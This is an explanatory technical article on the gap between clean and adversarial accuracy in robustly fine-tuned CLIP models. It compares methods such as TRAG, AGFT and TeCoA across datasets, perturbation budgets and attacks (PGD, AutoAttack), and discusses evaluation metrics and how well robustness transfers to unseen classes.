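Even the best adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models classify far fewer images correctly under attack than without an attack. The size of that gap depends on the model, the datasets, the perturbation budget and the attack, so ranking methods fairly requires results from the same test. Cui and colleagues ran a large test to evaluate their own method, TRAG.

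Researchers fine-tuned one CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on ImageNet with seven methods, then tested each resulting model on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. The perturbation limit was 2/255 in training and testing. They ran two of AutoAttack's four attacks on every image, for 20 steps each. APGD-CE increases the cross-entropy loss. Targeted APGD-DLR pushes the image towards particular wrong classes, using a loss that doesn't change if all the model's scores are multiplied by a constant. An answer counts as robust only if it is right on the clean image and stays right under both attacks, so an attack that happens to correct a wrong answer can't inflate the figures.

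| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Difference | Ratio | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.6% | 0.35% | 65.3 | 0.5% | 0.7 |
| TeCoA | 49.2% | 26.3% | 22.9 | 53.5% | 34.3 |
| TGA-ZSR | 52.6% | 29.3% | 23.3 | 55.8% | 37.6 |
| FARE | 57.1% | 29.3% | 27.8 | 51.4% | 38.8 |
| QT-AFT | 56.1% | 29.9% | 26.2 | 53.3% | 39.0 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.1% | 32.0% | 22.1 | 59.2% | 40.2 |
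| AGFT | 56.4% | 33.6% | 22.8 | 59.6% | 42.1 |
| TRAG | 59.6% | 35.1% | 24.5 | 58.9% | 44.2 |

The last three columns follow from the two accuracies. They rank the methods differently.

### Difference, ratio and harmonic mean

The clean-robust gap is clean accuracy $a$ minus robust accuracy $b$, which is the share of all images that the model classifies correctly only when they aren't attacked. A smaller gap doesn't always mean a better model, since a model that gave every image the same answer would have no gap. TeCoA has a smaller gap (22.9 points) than TRAG (24.5), although TRAG is more accurate by 10.4 points on clean images and by 8.8 points under attack. TRAG's gap is wider only because a few of its additional correct answers become wrong under attack.

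The ratio, $b/a$, is the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack. It corrects some of these errors but introduces others. For example, TRAG is more accurate than AGFT and PMG-AFT both with and without an attack, but has a lower ratio than either. FARE is also more accurate than TeCoA in both conditions, but has a lower ratio.

The harmonic mean $H$ avoids this problem. Since $1/H$ is the average of $1/a$ and $1/b$, raising either accuracy always raises $H$. But $H$ also sets a particular trade-off between the two. At TRAG's accuracies, one more point of robust accuracy adds as much to $H$ as $(a/b)^2$, or 2.9, more points of clean accuracy. In this table, $H$ ranks the seven methods in the same order as robust accuracy alone.

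Someone choosing a model could instead estimate the share $q$ of images that an attacker will alter, and compare the expected accuracy $(1-q)a+qb$. FARE then beats PMG-AFT if attackers alter fewer than about 53% of the images, while PMG-AFT has the higher harmonic mean whatever the share. The original CLIP beats TRAG if the share is below about 15%. This calculation gives all errors equal weight, but errors on altered images may do more harm if an attacker chooses the images that matter most.

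The share of the original CLIP's correct answers that a fine-tuned model keeps under attack was given earlier for TeCoA (34.5%) and AGFT (45.0%). Cui and colleagues found that TRAG kept 46.3% and FARE 39.7%. Because this share is measured against the original CLIP, a method can't raise it by doing worse on clean images. But it doesn't reflect the fine-tuned model's clean accuracy, so it can't replace reporting both clean and robust accuracy.

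### The gap by dataset and budget

Results vary enormously across the 16 datasets, which the average doesn't show. These are TRAG's results on five of them. The researchers trained a separate model for each budget and attacked it at the same budget.

| Dataset | Clean, 2/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Ratio, 2/255 | Gap, 1/255 | Gap, 2/255 | Gap, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 (ten everyday classes) | 95.7% | 81.0% | 85% | 7.6 | 14.7 | 31.7 |
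| ImageNet | 71.2% | 41.5% | 58% | 22.2 | 29.7 | 41.5 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 62.8% | 19.9% | 32% | 35.7 | 42.9 | 43.5 |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 45.3% | 11.4% | 25% | 29.5 | 33.9 | 34.9 |
| FGVC Aircraft (aircraft models) | 13.5% | 3.5% | 26% | 10.4 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| Average of all 16 | 59.6% | 35.1% | 59% | 19.3 | 24.5 | 32.4 |

At 2/255, TRAG's smallest gap across the 16 datasets was on aircraft, where it got almost nothing right under attack. That gap shrank as the attacks grew stronger, because clean accuracy was too low to leave room for a large drop. TeCoA's average gap also shrank at larger budgets, from 24.0 points at 3/255 to 23.5 at 4/255, as its clean accuracy fell from 42.9% to 37.5%.

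The wide spread is not limited to TRAG. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (April 2026) reports that the best model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 86.7% on STL10, 21.2% on car models and 9.0% on aircraft.

Testing a model only at 1/255 makes it look more robust than it is, because an attacker can use a larger budget than the one used in training. Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested their AGFT model, trained at 1/255, at several budgets. Averaged over 15 datasets, its accuracy was 61.4% on clean images. Under 20 steps of PGD, it was 46.6% at 1/255, 29.8% at 2/255, 16.6% at 3/255 and 8.9% at 4/255. The gap between clean and robust accuracy therefore grew from 15 points to 52. TGA-ZSR was nearly six points behind AGFT at 1/255 but ahead of it at 4/255.

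Larger networks have somewhat smaller gaps. With CLIP's ViT-L/14, TRAG reached 70.8% on clean images and 49.5% under attack at 2/255, a gap of 21.2 points. The share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack rose from 59% to 70%.

### Does robustness carry over to unseen classes?

TRAG keeps 58% of its clean accuracy under attack on ImageNet and 59% on the other 15 datasets. By this measure, its robustness appears to transfer fully to classes that were not in the fine-tuning data.

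The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the tests differ in difficulty. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and STL10 has ten, so an attacker has many more wrong answers to aim for on ImageNet. TeCoA, which is fine-tuned on ImageNet, keeps 42% of its clean accuracy under attack there and 54% on the other datasets, but it would be absurd to conclude that fine-tuning on a class makes a model less robust on it.

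Two of the 15 other datasets also contain only ImageNet classes, shown in unusual styles. The results look different when the remaining 13 are sorted by subject. Six contain common objects and animals, many of which ImageNet includes in some form (Caltech101, Caltech256, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10 and a set of cat and dog breeds). The other seven cover textures, satellite images, aircraft, flowers, food, car models and scenes. The averages below are calculated from the accuracies that Cui and colleagues list for each dataset.

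| Test data | Original CLIP, clean | TRAG, clean | TRAG, robust | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 29.7 | 58% |
| ImageNet classes in other styles (2 datasets) | 53.5% | 51.4% | 28.5% | 23.0 | 55% |
| Common objects and animals (6) | 84.7% | 82.8% | 59.1% | 23.7 | 71% |
| Other subjects (7) | 53.2% | 40.4% | 15.5% | 24.9 | 38% |

The gap is almost the same in the last three rows, but on common objects and animals 71% of correct answers stay correct under attack, compared with 38% on the other subjects. The other subjects are the better guide to unseen classes, although the division is rough because ImageNet includes a few dishes, flowers and scenes.

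Progress on those seven datasets has been slower than the overall averages suggest. TeCoA, from 2022, keeps 37.5% of its clean accuracy under attack there, almost the same share as TRAG. TRAG classifies more images correctly under attack (15.5%, against 11.7% for TeCoA) mainly because its clean accuracy is higher. TRAG's lead over AGFT under attack disappears on these datasets, where AGFT reaches 15.6%.

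Part of the difference between the groups must come from difficulty, since telling two car models apart takes finer detail than telling a car from a dog. Comparing Food101 with Caltech256 partly controls for this. The original CLIP was about equally accurate on both, at 83.5% and 84.7%, and Caltech256 has more than twice as many classes. After TRAG, clean accuracy was 62.8% on Food101 and 81.2% on Caltech256, and robust accuracy was 19.9% and 57.4%. Dishes might still be easier to confuse under attack for reasons unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

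Robustness is still possible on classes that differ in fine detail. ΔCLIP, which was trained on attacked images from the start, lost less than four points on car models at 4/255, twice the perturbation budget at which TRAG lost 34. But ΔCLIP is a much larger network and had probably seen cars in training. In the within-dataset test of prompt tuning described earlier, robustness gained on seen classes also did not carry over to unseen ones. Together these results suggest that robustness transfers well to classes similar to those in the fine-tuning data and poorly to others.

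### What "unseen" leaves out

Dishes and car models are rare in ImageNet but presumably not in CLIP's pretraining data, since the original model's 83.5% accuracy on Food101 would otherwise be hard to explain. The tests therefore measure how much of CLIP's existing knowledge remains after fine-tuning and how much of it becomes robust. They can't measure how a robust model would perform on a class that is new to CLIP. Clean accuracy would presumably be lower on such a class, but the gap could be larger or smaller.

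OpenAI has not released the training data, so outsiders can't check it for particular classes. Researchers could instead search a public collection, pick test classes that it lacks, and repeat the comparison with a model pretrained on that collection.

The tests are also easier than real use because they limit the model's choices. For a picture from Food101, the model chooses among 101 dishes, without ImageNet's 1,000 classes as options. This is the standard setting of zero-shot learning. In the generalized setting, where the seen classes are also options, an attacker could also exploit any bias towards them, as happened with attribute models.

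Attribute benchmarks come closer to testing truly unseen classes, because none of the ten test animals in the usual AWA2 split are among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But their results can't be compared with CLIP's. ATZSL's estimated gap on AWA2 at 2/255 is 19.6 points, less than TRAG's average of 24.5, but ATZSL was tested on only ten animals, after training on 40 others from the same collection, and against the weaker attacks of 2019. The estimate also assumes a clean accuracy of 60%. Fu and colleagues dismiss the earlier attribute-based work as having "achieved only slight improvements", but no shared test exists to rank the two approaches.

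Even among CLIP experiments, the choice of fine-tuning data can matter more than the choice of method. *Zero-Shot Robustness of Vision Language Models Via Confidence-Aware Weighting* (Naghavian and Tavassolipour, 2025) lists TeCoA at 27.2% under AutoAttack at 1/255 after fine-tuning on TinyImageNet. In the AGFT experiments, which used nearly the same test datasets, TeCoA reached 37.0% after fine-tuning on the full ImageNet. Clean accuracy was 44.2% with TinyImageNet and 56.9% with ImageNet, so the weaker model again had the smaller gap, 16.9 points against 19.9.

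### PGD and AutoAttack

The choice of attack changes the gap as well. The AGFT experiments ran PGD and AutoAttack on the same fine-tuned models, with these average robust accuracies:

| Method | 1/255, PGD | 1/255, AutoAttack | 4/255, PGD | 4/255, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 38.5% | 37.0% | 14.8% | 13.2% |
| TGA-ZSR | 40.8% | 39.9% | 21.1% | 19.8% |
| GLADIATOR | 43.5% | 41.9% | 18.3% | 13.8% |
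| AGFT | 46.6% | 42.8% | 25.0% | 21.3% |

PGD overstated TeCoA's robustness by about 1.5 points and AGFT's by nearly 4. At 4/255, GLADIATOR, a fine-tuning method from 2025, led TeCoA by 3.5 points under PGD but by only half a point under AutoAttack. Measuring with PGD alone can therefore exaggerate a method's lead over another method as well as its robustness.

PGD's overstatement of AGFT's robustness is probably related to the model's low confidence. AGFT is trained on softened predictions, and its predicted class had an average probability of 24% on clean images, compared with 54% for TeCoA. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss pushes an image away from the right class and towards the wrong ones in proportion to their probabilities. When those probabilities are spread over many classes, PGD pushes towards all of them, while a better attack would concentrate on the closest rival. The C&W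 attack, which compares the right class with its closest rival, reduced AGFT's accuracy to 43.1% at 1/255, almost as low as AutoAttack did. Cui and colleagues report all of these figures, so readers of the AGFT paper can correct for the overstatement.

PGD can overestimate robustness by much more when the model is undefended. At 1/255, Naghavian and Tavassolipour report that the original CLIP averages 5.1% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 0.09% under AutoAttack. On STL10, the figures were 26.1% and 0.03%. A likely cause is their PGD step size. Each step changes a pixel value by the full amount the attacker is allowed in total, so the search jumps between extremes and can't settle on values in between. Their results for FARE are 20.3% under AutoAttack and 18.8% under PGD, although AutoAttack is the stronger attack and should give the lower figure. They took these baselines from an earlier paper,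 so the two numbers may not describe the same model.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports that attacks computed with 32-bit numbers are significantly stronger than the same attacks computed with 16-bit numbers, which some earlier evaluations used.

The gap between clean and robust accuracy can even be negative. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) describes a test-time defence that classified 93.8% of attacked images correctly at 4/255 with one CLIP model, well above its accuracy on clean images. True robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged. A negative gap means that the attack gave the defence information about the right answer. An attack on undefended CLIP pushes each image away from its correct class, and a defence can infer that class from the direction of the push. An attacker who knew about the defence would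 not reveal the class this way. Kim and Um report newer results for MAC, with averages of 66.6% clean and 36.8% robust accuracy over five datasets. That gap of 29.7 points was also measured with an attack on plain CLIP, so it isn't directly comparable to TRAG's.

### How much of the gap is specific to zero-shot learning

Classifiers trained on labelled images of every test class also have a gap between clean and robust accuracy. The standard reference is *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that evaluates more than 120 models with AutoAttack and invites researchers to submit attacks designed for a particular defence. Its main CIFAR-10 test uses a perturbation budget of 8/255, according to CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*. *Initial Query*, a test question for language models on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces part of the leaderboard. The top entry in that excerpt is a 2023 model with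 93.3% clean and 71.1% robust accuracy, a gap of 22.2 points. A later model by Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% robust accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, TRAG's gap was 29.2 points at 2/255 (86.0% clean and 56.8% robust) and 48.7 points at 4/255 (82.1% and 33.4%). A smaller perturbation budget can't lower a fixed model's robust accuracy, so the supervised model's gap at 4/255 is at most 22.2 points. A classifier built for these ten classes can therefore avoid at least 26 points of TRAG's gap at that budget.

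Not all of those 26 points are due to zero-shot learning. The supervised model used a different network and trained on 50 million artificial images in addition to the real ones. CLIP also enlarges the CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224. Attacks usually apply to the enlarged image, where they can change 49 times as many values.

TRAG was trained on labelled ImageNet images, but its gap there at 2/255 was still 29.7 points, compared with an average of 24.2 on the other 15 datasets. Training on labelled images of the test classes clearly doesn't close the gap by itself. ΔCLIP's gap on ImageNet was only 14.8 points at twice the perturbation budget, so network size and the amount of robust training must account for much of the gap.

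Some of the gap may be impossible to close at large perturbation budgets, because some attacked images no longer fit their original labels. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this is true of about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Perturbations at 2/255 are a quarter as large, so they should cause this problem in far fewer images, and nearly all of TRAG's remaining errors under attack are probably real mistakes.
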